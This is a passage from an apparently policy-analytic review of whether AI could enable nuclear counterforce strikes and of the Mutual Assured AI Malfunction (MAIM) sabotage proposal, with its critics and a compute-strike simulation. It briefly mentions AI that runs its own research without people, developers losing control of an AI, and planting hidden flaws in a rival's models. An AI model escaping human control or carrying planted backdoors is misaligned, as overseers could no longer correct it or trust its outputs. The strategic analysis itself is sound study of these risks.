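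Geography also makes some fleets safer than others. American missile submarines sail directly into the open Atlantic and Pacific, and Stefanick (2025) judges that a campaign against them would be enormously expensive and its outcome highly uncertain. Soviet submarines were noisier and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, and the US Navy tracked them well for part of the Cold War. Winter-Levy says that even then the Navy never came close to being capable of a complete disarming strike. Russian and Chinese submarines now generally patrol nearer home, where their own forces can protect them. A defender can also jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

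### Finding mobile launchers

Unlike the United States, Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks, which they can hide in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting. AI is well suited to finding these trucks because intelligence agencies collect more satellite pictures and intercepted signals than their analysts can examine. China has also paraded its launchers in public, so there are plenty of images for training a recognition system.

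The attacker also needs up-to-date information on where launchers are. After half an hour, a launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 30 kilometres of where it was sighted, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres in open country. If the attacker could cut the delay between sighting and impact to six minutes, the area would shrink to about 110 square kilometres. But a launcher that drove twice as fast could reach an area four times as large in the same time, which is why Winter-Levy counts faster driving among the cheap countermeasures. Decoys and road netting are also cheap. In a crisis, the defender could shoot down satellites to create gaps in the attacker's coverage, though this would be highly provocative.

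The launchers are far more exposed in peacetime, when Russia and China keep them in known garrisons. Pimpale's longer study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, therefore considers a surprise peacetime attack the most technically feasible kind. Most of the arsenal would be at fixed locations, and the attacker would have to find only a handful of submarines at sea. A worried defender could make this much harder within days by sending more launchers and submarines on patrol. That would cost far less than the attacker's satellites, but it would give crews more chances to make mistakes with nuclear weapons.

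### Attacking command systems

Instead of destroying the weapons, an attacker might try to prevent anyone from ordering their use. American nuclear command, control and communications relies on more than 150 separate systems, including warning satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. AI would not help much against the strongest parts. The attacker may already know where some command bunkers are, but these lie about 700 metres underground, where they could survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon.

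Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to make a difference, and also the hardest to assess. An attacker would probably have to stay inside the enemy's network for a long time, at the risk of discovery, and could test its software only on an imperfect model of that network. Pimpale doubts that AI could hack launch-on-warning systems outright, which let a state fire its missiles when sensors detect an attack, before the first warheads land. But he thinks flaws that AI discovers in these systems might still confuse or delay a response. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that autonomous weapons could attack command systems and nuclear forces especially quickly.

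A successful cyberattack would probably cut communications for only hours or days, and the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government in that time. Nuclear powers have also prepared for losing contact with their forces. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation if the commander concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation if its leaders were dead.

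States can strengthen their command systems by isolating them further from outside networks and using codes printed on paper. Goldstein and Salib expect a sufficiently frightened government to go further. It might authorise more officers to launch, or build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone regularly stops it. Such measures would make an attacker less confident of success but greatly increase the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch.

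Cyber tools could arrive faster than any of the physical systems, because they need no new satellites or factories. A state might gain an advantage within months, and its rival might not notice.

### Building missile defences at scale

Missile defence would allow an attacker to miss some warheads in its first strike. In the earlier example, each of the 300 warheads had a 1 percent chance of surviving. If defences then stopped 90 percent of the survivors, each warhead's chance of reaching its target would fall to 1 in 1,000, and the chance that none got through would rise from 5 percent to 74 percent.

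Current defences are far from able to stop a full attack. Pimpale counts 44 American interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. Firing four at each warhead would give a 96 percent chance of stopping it if the interceptors failed independently. But that would use up the supply after 11 warheads, and China has hundreds of missiles.

The same 44 interceptors would be much more effective against only three surviving warheads, since the attacker could fire at least 14 at each. But if the three warheads flew among 41 convincing decoys, the attacker would have only one interceptor for each object, and its chance of stopping all three warheads would fall to about 17 percent. AI might help the attacker tell warheads from decoys, but this would require good data on the decoys, which its enemy has strong reason to hide or falsify.

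Pimpale envisages thousands of cheap ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 more in orbit. His case depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of adding a weapon with the price of neutralising it. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so defence costs more than attack. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's price stayed the same, defence would be cheaper. But that would take a hundredfold reduction, and the tenfold reduction that Pimpale forecasts in his shorter essay would only make the two prices equal.

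Even a tenfold cost reduction would be difficult. Pimpale examined the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spent 28 to 48 percent of their total on research and development and another 21 to 22 percent on administration and sales. If AI eliminated both categories, the remaining production costs would be 31 to 51 percent of the original total, only a two- to threefold reduction. A tenfold reduction would also require cutting production costs by roughly 70 to 80 percent.

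Pimpale expects large savings in production. Star trackers, which satellites use to work out their orientation, can sell for more than $100,000, although their physical parts may cost only a few thousand. He attributes much of the difference to research and testing costs spread over small production runs. The argument is reasonable, but it holds only if AI transforms manufacturing as well as paperwork and design.

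Missile defences would also take a long time to build, and rivals could find ways around them. Winter-Levy cites an American discussion of spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Rivals would see such a system being built and could respond with more missiles, more decoys or missiles that manoeuvre in flight. They could also deliver weapons by other means. Fearon notes that Russian worries about American missile defence appear to have contributed to the development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead.

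### New weapons

AI might invent something that nobody has thought of. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that the advantage from superintelligence would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents". Goldstein and Salib describe his proposal, in which superintelligent AI would locate the enemy's weapons with new sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. They accept that this could work but are unsure that it would. Nuclear weapons use old, simple technology, the United States does not connect them to networks that an attacker could hack directly, and many of the weapons are under the sea.

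Fearon objects that if superintelligence is assumed to do anything the laws of physics allow, policy becomes impossible to discuss, because someone can always imagine a way around any defence. He suggests starting with what it could not do. It could not predict a coin flip in a closed room, so a commander could use chance to decide where to send forces. It would also lack much of the information needed to predict complicated events. Even if it designed a remarkable weapon, people would still have to build the factories, train the operators and settle thousands of small disagreements. These limits would slow a superintelligence, but some nuclear forces might still not survive one.

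*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that AI would provide a decisive military advantage only if it improved military power too suddenly for rivals to keep up or interfere, and also undermined nuclear deterrence. A weapon that met only one of these conditions would leave the losing side in a bad position but probably able to defend itself.

### Overwhelming economic growth

A country with AGI might outgrow its rivals economically. If two economies started equal and one grew by 30 percent a year while the other grew by 3 percent, the faster one would be ten times as large after about ten years. It could then afford military projects that its rival could not match.

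Economic size alone does not defeat a nuclear deterrent, as Fearon's example of North Korea shows. Winter-Levy puts the combined economy of the United States and South Korea at about 1,000 times North Korea's. At the growth rates above, a country would need about 30 years to gain that advantage over a rival that started out equal. Goldstein and Salib think the leader would gain much more in proxy wars, where neither side could credibly threaten to use nuclear weapons. The loser might have to give up influence abroad while remaining safe from invasion.

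CNAS identifies five ways in which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over the information environment, new military capabilities, loss of control over AI, and political effects. Some of these could weaken the country that develops AGI first. AGI also adds to national power only if it does valuable work more cheaply than the alternatives. The Modern War Institute at West Point notes that earlier technologies with broad uses, such as electricity, took years or decades to spread, and that a country's ability to adopt them often mattered more than whether it invented them.

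### Whether the defender has time

Most of the disagreement is about speed. Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years before it could disarm its rival. He expects the leader's AI to defeat each of the rival's countermeasures faster than the rival could develop new ones. Winter-Levy and Lalwani reply that many countermeasures need no advanced AI, and that the attacker has to overcome all of them at once. The Modern War Institute adds that AI can also help the defender, for example by operating underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine.

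AI may advance faster than Pimpale assumed. He expected it to complete multi-day software tasks by the early 2030s. In November 2026, the AI evaluation organisation METR reported that public models could already complete software tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, succeeding about half the time. But Pimpale acknowledges that the need for physical experiments would eventually limit even an infinitely capable AI, and satellites still need launches and sea trials.

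The most dangerous case would be a sudden improvement in how a state analyses the intelligence it already collects. Winter-Levy notes that rivals might not know about such an improvement, whereas they could see a new missile shield or large numbers of sensors at sea. He thinks a very fast rise in AI capabilities could leave the defender vulnerable for a time, although the attacker's government would still need time to test the new methods and trust them.

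The evidence suggests that deterrence would hold against a state that moved at the normal pace of military procurement. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a forthcoming study by Coates that also finds a decisive strategic advantage unlikely, because many demanding technical conditions would have to be met at once. None of these assessments can rule out a sudden breakthrough, and much of the information needed to judge the safety of nuclear forces is secret.

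### What a rival may believe

Mueller's warning that stability depends on what leaders expect of AI also applies to nuclear deterrents. Jim Mitre of RAND and the other editors of the collection by Kreps and colleagues praise Fearon's argument as sober but share Mueller's concern. Public boasting could persuade a government that its deterrent is about to fail when it is not. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) described a Chinese study of an AI system that could reportedly detect 95 percent of submarines, and asked whether it was a bluff. A frightened leader might remember only the 95 percent figure, but even if it were accurate and the detections independent, the system would have only a 60 percent chance of finding all of ten submarines.

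History suggests that the stronger state would probably not use such an advantage to launch a surprise attack. According to Pimpale, a secret American study found in 1983 that, under generous assumptions, a new missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. The United States did not attempt such a strike. Fearon also thinks a planned disarming strike is unlikely, and worries more about what each side might fear in an intense crisis, when leaders could feel pressure to use their weapons before losing them. The weaker state has less reason to be reassured by this record, because the stronger state could blackmail it without attacking.

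*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless activity as hard to imagine. It adds that either might still risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. Katzke and Futerman explain that a government could decide to take this risk because a limited attack on AI facilities might bring only a limited response, while waiting might mean permanently losing its deterrent.

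Such a government would have safer options than attacking, such as sending more submarines to sea or building more decoys. It would prefer to attack only if it expected the rival's AI to overcome those measures too. But Pimpale argues that interference with a rival's AI works only before the most capable systems exist. The government would therefore have to decide years before anyone could know whether its submarines were in danger.

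## The proposal for mutual sabotage, its critics and their replies

A government that has to decide so early can only guess how dangerous its rival's AI will become, and the rival can only guess what would provoke an attack. In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed a way to make this guessing less dangerous. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The paper describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a situation in which any state trying to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

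The proposal drew detailed criticism within weeks. That September, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered the main critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025).

### The prediction and the recommendation

MAIM combines a prediction with a recommendation. The prediction is that states will sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance whether or not anyone advises them to. A state with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers could develop new weapons faster than others could counter them. Its rivals could not trust a promise of restraint, for the reasons Fearon gives. They could also act in time, because frontier AI needs expensive hardware in datacenters that are too large and hot to bury easily, and most AI companies have weak security.

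Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that runs entirely without people. Rivals would fear it because it might turn a small lead into an enormous one, or produce an AI that nobody could control. The risk of losing control would also alarm the leading country's allies.

Under the proposal, governments would accept their vulnerability to sabotage and try to make it more stable. They would tell each other what they would attack and in what order, and leave their own projects open to attack.

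*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates the two parts more clearly than the original paper did. Delaney takes the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. The prediction then requires that China expects a sole American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, that China attacks hard enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and that the United States backs down instead of fighting. He estimates about a one in four chance that all three happen.

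Even if the prediction came true, sabotage could end in a disastrous war. The recommendation could be sound even if the prediction were false, because governments might be too complacent to threaten sabotage even if doing so would make the world safer.

In their paper, the authors present MAIM as the situation that the AI powers are already in, while in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* they expect it to become the default. No attack is publicly known, which fits the TIME version better, although perhaps nobody has yet made the kind of bid for dominance that would provoke one.

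### The ladder and the stabilising measures

The proposal arranges possible attacks on an escalation ladder, an ordered list of increasingly severe actions:

1. Espionage, to learn how far the rival has got.
2. Covert sabotage, such as interfering with the training of a model.
3. Open cyberattacks on the project.
4. Kinetic strikes on datacenters.
5. Wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI.

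Starting with a small attack gives the rival a chance to back down. It also lets the attacker find out whether that is enough, as David Abecassis points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Delaney tops his version of the ladder with nuclear attacks on AI infrastructure, including detonations high in the atmosphere to damage electronics across a country. He thinks China would be much less likely to use these than cyberattacks. But the saboteur could still be the first to use a nuclear weapon, so the danger comes from the sabotage itself as well as from the victim's retaliation.

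*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes several measures to keep a conflict from escalating. Governments would explain their escalation ladders to each other in advance, so that a limited attack would not look like the start of a general war. They would build datacenters far from cities, where a strike would kill fewer people. Inspections and checks on the location of chips would help rivals tell a dangerous project from a datacenter that only serves consumers.

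They also advise against making AI projects too secure. Their forum summary, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, prioritizes security that can stop terrorists and disloyal employees over security that can stop a superpower. A rival government could then still watch the most dangerous projects and disrupt them without bombs.

Some of these measures could make an attack more tempting by making it less costly. In the worked example of preventive war, a government facing a steep decline waited when the cost of war was 0.5 but attacked when it was 0.1. Bombing a remote datacenter with few staff would kill fewer people than bombing one beside a city, but a frightened government might also find it easier to order the strike. The measures would reduce the overall danger only if the lower risk of escalation outweighed the higher risk of attack.

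### How MAIM differs from MAD

The name MAIM invites comparison with mutual assured destruction. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that they think made nuclear deterrence effective and ask whether MAIM meets them.

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence by sabotaging AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | A nuclear attack is unmistakable | AI advances by degrees |
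| Visibility | Incoming missiles can be seen | Projects may be hidden, and their power is hard to judge |
| Attribution | The victim knows who attacked | AI-enabled attacks may be hard to trace |
| Surviving a first strike | The victim can very probably still retaliate | Unclear |
| Effectiveness | Retaliation would very probably be devastating | Sabotage may fail |
| Control | Weapons do not launch themselves | Developers might lose control of an AI |
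| Mutual understanding | Both sides know the rules | Few governments have accepted the idea |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that much of this comparison is irrelevant because MAD threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens action before a rival's project can succeed. A saboteur does not need to survive a first strike, and sabotage can stop a project equally well if nobody knows who did it. They add that MAD has worked for decades even though its assumptions have often held only imperfectly.

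For the purpose of stopping a project, this answers the objections about attribution and surviving a first strike. But attribution still matters afterward, because a country that misidentifies who ruined its training run may retaliate against a state that did nothing.

The difference in timing also has a drawback. Leaders keep the peace under MAD by doing nothing, and they have to carry out their threat only if deterrence has already failed. A government following MAIM has to attack first, before its rival has harmed anyone, if it believes the rival has ignored its warnings. If the rival has nuclear weapons, the saboteur has to fear retaliation, so MAD protects the rival. The saboteur therefore has to convince the rival that it will risk nuclear war over a datacenter, and also needs the rival not to start one when attacked.

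Hendrycks and Khoja often call such sabotage pre-emptive, although by the usual definition it is preventive. They try to justify the term by arguing that a rival with sole access to superintelligence would be an imminent threat to other states' survival, and that pursuing such dominance could itself count as an act of war. If governments accepted this argument, sabotage would look more like self-defence, and Mueller's point that pre-emptive war may be legal could apply to it. Few are likely to accept it while AI companies describe their work as ordinary commerce.

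### Whether rivals can see enough

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold accepts much of the reasoning behind MAIM but doubts that governments could watch each other well enough for MAIM to work. His article *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) identifies four difficulties.

Chips, computing power and datacenters are the easiest things to count, but progress also depends on better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it surprised senior American officials because it needed far less infrastructure than American models of the time. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for a rival to confirm it. Spies would have to follow many laboratories at many sites, including at least a dozen in the United States. Spying can also cause a crisis, because an agent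 who can monitor a project can usually steal from it too.

A false alarm or a missed threat could be disastrous. In Arnold's example, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips, concludes that it is close to superintelligence and attacks, but China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. If American spies instead missed a powerful new model design, the United States would fail to act. Each side also knows that the other may attack on bad information, which gives it a reason to attack first.

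False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is close to decisive AI, and that a government's intelligence service would raise the alarm 90 percent of the time if the rival were close and 10 percent of the time if it were not. About two-thirds of its alarms would then be false, but an alarm would still raise the chance that the rival was close from 5 to 32 percent. In the worked example of preventive war, the government would attack if that chance were above about 5 percent when the losses from war were set at 0.5, and above 30 percent when they were set at 6. An alarm would therefore lead it to attack in both cases, even though the rival was probably not close.

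Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race for superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that governments would fear hidden breakthroughs even if nobody had proposed a system of deterrence, and that inspections would reduce mistakes. They also expect an intelligence recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to detect it.

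They are right that MAIM did not create the problem. However, a government that has prepared sabotage and promised to use it can do more damage by acting on a false alarm than one that would respond by spending more on its own AI. Inspections would help, but Abecassis finds the plan for getting them circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade rivals to allow inspections, yet without inspections a government does not know when to carry out the threat. It could avoid this problem by threatening to attack targets it can already see, such as ordinary datacenters or sites unrelated to AI, but that would look like blackmail and might start the war that MAIM is meant to prevent. Arnold's objection therefore holds until governments have agreed to inspections for some other reason.

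### Where to draw the line

Even with perfect information, a government would not know when to attack unless it had decided what was unacceptable. Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI has no equivalent of a missile launch. A country could use "salami slicing", advancing in steps so small that none seems worth a war. If AI did 60 percent of a laboratory's research in the spring and 70 percent by the autumn, it would be hard to say which day the laboratory crossed a line.

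Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does have a red line, the intelligence recursion, and that deterrence does not always need a precise one. American generals have suggested that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its critical infrastructure. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. Delaney gives a similar example. Nobody has announced exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but Russia is still more cautious than it would be if its aircraft were in no danger.

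These examples show that vague threats can deter. But aircraft and blackouts are visible, and a government can decide after a blackout whether the attack was serious enough to punish. Under MAIM, a government must decide before any harm has occurred, using evidence about what software inside a rival's building is doing. Vagueness is more dangerous in that situation because the rival may be attacked while it still thinks it is within the limits.

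Abecassis also thinks a recursion would be too late a trigger, since it could happen too fast for a rival to identify it and respond. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can make a finished model considerably more capable by giving it better tools or further training. A model built for ordinary programming might therefore be nearly able to automate AI research before anyone decided to use it for that.

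Hendrycks and Khoja's longer timescale would help, but it may not leave time for every step of the escalation ladder. If a recursion took six months, and a rival needed two months to detect it and one to decide how to respond, only three would remain for covert sabotage, cyberattacks and negotiation. A government that feared running out of time might launch missiles without trying those steps first. The objection is weaker if a recursion takes years, because talks and smaller acts of sabotage could then show each side what the other would not tolerate.

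### Whether the threat is credible

In one of the earliest critiques, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued that even a believable threat might not stop a determined rival. A country loses its AI programme whether it halts the programme itself or another country sabotages it. If giving in is about as bad as being attacked, it might as well continue and hope the attack fails.

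Even if sabotage would probably succeed, the threat of it may not deter a country from trying to build superintelligence. Suppose superintelligence would be worth 100 to the country and the attempt would cost 5. With sabotage as the only penalty, the country will give up only if it thinks the chance of being stopped is above 95 percent. If it puts that chance at 60 percent, the attempt is worth 0.4 × 100 − 5 = 35, and its rival would have to threaten additional harm worth more than 35 to deter it. Abecassis also concludes that MAIM begins as deterrence by denial but, if sabotage is unreliable, has to become deterrence by punishment, which is more likely to escalate.

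He also notes that states may be cautious enough to abandon a project that is very likely to fail, even if its expected value is high. The calculation assumes that governments are indifferent to risk, and few are. But a government that expects its rival to dominate it permanently may accept almost any gamble.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping the race. A country that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection instead of research. It may avoid the riskiest methods, such as recursive self-improvement, if its rivals threaten to attack those. And if it builds defences while refusing inspections, the others learn that it has hostile intentions and can consider stronger measures. The first two effects seem likely, but the third assumes that only an aggressor would protect its datacenters, when a peaceful country that had heard its rivals discussing sabotage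 would protect them too.

The number of targets raises a separate doubt. Everlyn and colleagues counted more than 1,000 datacenter facilities in China alone, and an attacker might not know which of them mattered for frontier AI. This objection is strong against a threat to a country's entire AI industry, but weaker against a threat to disrupt one project on one very large campus, which is what Hendrycks and Khoja mainly have in mind. But if the project could continue elsewhere, the attacker would have to keep extending the threat to more campuses.

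Wildeford and Delaney think the fear of escalation is the biggest obstacle. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might risk nuclear war even on the third rung of the ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same American policy as evidence that ambiguous threats work. But if that policy deters large cyberattacks, it should also deter the open cyberattacks that MAIM relies on. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

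Delaney observes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, so American leaders might mistake a real threat for a bluff. Escalating gradually would make the threat more convincing, but each step would also give those in Washington who oppose any concession another reason to call for retaliation. Delaney thinks the United States would be more willing to settle if China offered to limit its own AI at the same time. If China sabotaged American projects while continuing its own, it would look like an enemy trying to win the race.

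Comments by two Chinese observers in September 2026 suggest how a strike might look from China. Both were responding to proposals from CNAS, not to MAIM. Jacob Stokes, a CNAS researcher, had discussed stopping Chinese AGI by means that included military strikes. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese newspaper Global Times, wrote that China should treat an attack on its datacenters as a declaration of war. He wanted China to retaliate against American bases and datacenters in the Asia-Pacific and against the United States itself, according to the Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026). He said his purpose was to prevent war by deterring an attack. Peng Jiahao, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, took the American talk of strikes as a sign of anxiety, according to 看看新闻's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026).

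Neither man speaks for the Chinese government, and a commentator can threaten retaliation more freely than a president can. But Hu's argument is the counter-threat that Wildeford and Delaney anticipated. A country can protect its datacenters by promising to punish anyone who attacks them, which costs much less than moving them underground.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials learn what superintelligence could do. They point out that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930, and that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare ways to disrupt it without needing a theory of AI. This practice makes the lower rungs of the escalation ladder quite believable. It lends much less credibility to kinetic strikes, which a head of government would have to order openly against a nuclear power. The RAND critics' doubts about MAIM are therefore strongest for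 kinetic strikes, which carry the greatest risk of nuclear war.

### Whether sabotage would work

Sabotage could fail even if nobody retaliated. Wildeford and Delaney note that a country can rebuild datacenters, move training to other sites or spread it across several. Abecassis adds that developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to a version saved before the attack. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. AI hardware may be harder to disable this way because it comes in different types and belongs to several companies. An operator that detects an attack can also switch off the power before the damage spreads.

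In the tabletop exercises Abecassis had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other in secret, but both kept advancing, though more slowly. Suppose each side loses two months of work to sabotage every six months. Both would progress at two-thirds of their normal speed, and the leader would still be ahead. This would leave more time for safety research or diplomacy, but the follower would still have a reason to consider something more violent.

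Delaney suggests that China could plant hidden flaws in American models or simply claim to have done so. The United States might then hesitate to use those models in its armed forces, even if it could find nothing wrong with them. Such a claim would be easy to make and would destroy nothing, but it could convince American leaders that an attack was already under way.

Hendrycks and Khoja rely mainly on how vulnerable AI projects are today. Protecting them properly would take a lot of time and effort and make whoever tried it less competitive. They do not expect MAIM to last forever, and want it to delay dangerous projects until governments can move to a system based on verification. *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, also treats deterrence as temporary, because algorithms and chips would keep improving during any delay until a developer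 could build equally dangerous AI without an enormous datacenter.

AI companies' poor security today is good evidence that sabotage could cause delays, but little evidence that it could stop a project that a government had decided to protect. How the security improves also matters for the nuclear risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI might find and fix software flaws so effectively that cyberattacks stopped working, while better surveillance made covert sabotage harder. Deterrence would then depend on missiles alone. A government could no longer express alarm by damaging some computers, and would have to choose between bombing a rival and accepting its lead.

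This gives some support to the advice not to make datacenters secure against superpowers. But the same weakness that lets a rival disrupt a project may also let the rival steal the finished model. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, one defender of MAIM welcomes this to some extent, arguing that theft is a kind of maiming attack because it narrows the gap between countries. Theft also destroys nothing. Governments that want to keep their lead will not welcome it, and they have strong commercial and military reasons to secure their models anyway.

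A country might also reject the arrangement entirely. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States would fortify its datacenters, conceal its progress and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without good coordination. According to the comment, this could work but would be destabilising, and a rival could respond by threatening any large underground datacenter while it was still under construction. That would bring the confrontation forward by years, to before the datacenter contained any AI.

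Countries with little AI of their own would be the least willing to wait. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a state such as Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Russia also has few frontier projects for others to sabotage in return, so there would be little of the mutual vulnerability that is supposed to steady relations between the United States and China.

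### Earlier red lines

To work out what a better version of MAIM would need, Abecassis drew seven conditions from research on deterrence. A country must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing the red line, and its rivals must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. The rivals must also be able and willing to carry out their threat. The threatened harm must outweigh what the country hopes to gain, and the country's leaders must respond to costs and benefits.

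He considers the red line MAIM's main failure and suggests drawing it much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large datacenters. Rivals can see a factory or datacenter long before they can tell what an AI can do. He would also combine threats with rewards, such as a share of the benefits of AI for countries that hold back. However, his version would stop the development of advanced AI altogether, including much that is useful and harmless.

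Earlier red lines would be easier to monitor, but monitoring them would still be difficult. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei's Horinger campus has the equivalent of 36,000 to 141,000 H100 chips, so they could not say whether Huawei had broken a limit of 100,000. Their central estimate is 81,000, about 7 percent of the capacity of the American campus Colossus 2, which would therefore have the equivalent of more than a million H100s. A limit of 100,000 would require the United States to dismantle its largest datacenters, while a limit above Colossus 2 would not restrict China for years. Abecassis's proposal solves much of the problem of detecting when a red line is crossed, but governments would still have to agree on where to set it.

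### Comparing the nuclear risks of racing and deterrence

The case for MAIM depends on whether it would be safer than the alternatives. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma in which each country gets a payoff of 3 if neither races for AGI and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, so each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1, because haste makes catastrophes more likely, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because winning may not bring a decisive advantage.

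After these changes, a country does no better by racing than by holding back if its rival holds back. If its rival races, it still does better to race, getting 1 instead of 0. If the threat of sabotage lowered the value of racing alone from 3 to 2, each country would do better to hold back as long as it expected the other to do so. But this works only if both governments believe the threat and trust each other to hold back, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a central danger is that some government will not have understood the rules.

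The two philosophers argue that racing and deterrence both make nuclear war more likely. A race would speed up the development of AI that could locate nuclear forces, and it would leave less time to negotiate or calm a crisis. Military use of AI could also shorten the time leaders have to make decisions. Deterrence could lead to war if a government wrongly believed that a rival was training its most advanced AI in a particular datacenter and fired missiles at it. They conclude that they cannot determine which course carries the greater nuclear risk.

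Invented numbers show why the comparison is difficult. Suppose that without MAIM there is a 50 percent chance that some country will make a bid for dominance, and a 10 percent chance that a rival will attack it if it does, so the chance of an attack is 5 percent. Suppose MAIM reduces the chance of a bid to 20 percent, but its prepared plans and public threats raise the chance that a rival will respond with an attack to 50 percent. The chance of an attack doubles to 10 percent, even though MAIM has prevented most bids. If the ladder kept attacks so limited that each was half as likely to lead to nuclear war, the nuclear risk would be the same with MAIM as without it. Small changes to any of these figures would make the risk higher or lower with MAIM than without it, and nobody has good evidence for the figures.

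Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM the best option, but they mainly compare it with a secretive, heavily fortified race for superintelligence. MAIM could well be safer than that and still be more dangerous than an approach that gave governments less reason to attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, for example, Mazarr favours mutual restraint, and Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would rely on making the country resilient. Hendrycks and Khoja's case is most persuasive for the parts of MAIM that governments could adopt without attacking or threatening to attack, such as inspections and talks about what each side would find intolerable.

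## A simulation of strikes on computing power

Even if a government dared to bomb a rival's datacenters, it might not gain much time. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI?* (2026) simulates attacks on a country's AI chips and estimates how much they would delay its reaching superintelligence. In the simulation, attacks on compute alone delayed a determined country by a few years but never stopped it, which weakens the case for the part of MAIM that relies on kinetic strikes.

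The author is probably Felix Choussat of the Center for AI Safety, whose profile in AI Frontiers mentions earlier work on modelling "compute-based AI deterrence". Delaney, who reviewed the arguments for and against MAIM, mentored the project.

### How the simulation works

The simulation starts with the amount of effective compute a country needs to train either a superhuman AI researcher or a superintelligence. Effective compute combines a developer's physical computing power with the efficiency of its algorithms. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips and finds a method that trains an equally good model with half the computation. Its chips can now do what 200,000 could do with the old method, so its effective compute has doubled. If an attack then destroys half the chips, the developer's effective compute falls back to its level before the discovery.

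Some discoveries have been much larger than this. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, can process all the words in a passage at once, while earlier designs processed them one after another. According to *how powerful ai gets cheap*, it probably raised effective compute more than sevenfold when it appeared in 2017. A sevenfold gain would make up for a developer losing about 86 percent of its chips.

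The second ingredient is a forecast of how much compute each country will have. The simulation starts from Romeo Dean's forecast of worldwide growth and uses data from Epoch AI to divide the total between countries and between clusters within them. The third is a model of algorithmic progress from the AI Futures Project. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes this group as a nonprofit research foundation, known for the scenario AI 2027, that now wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. In its model, developers find better algorithms by using compute to run experiments and AI research assistants. Destroying a developer's chips therefore leaves it with less hardware for training and also slows its algorithmic progress.

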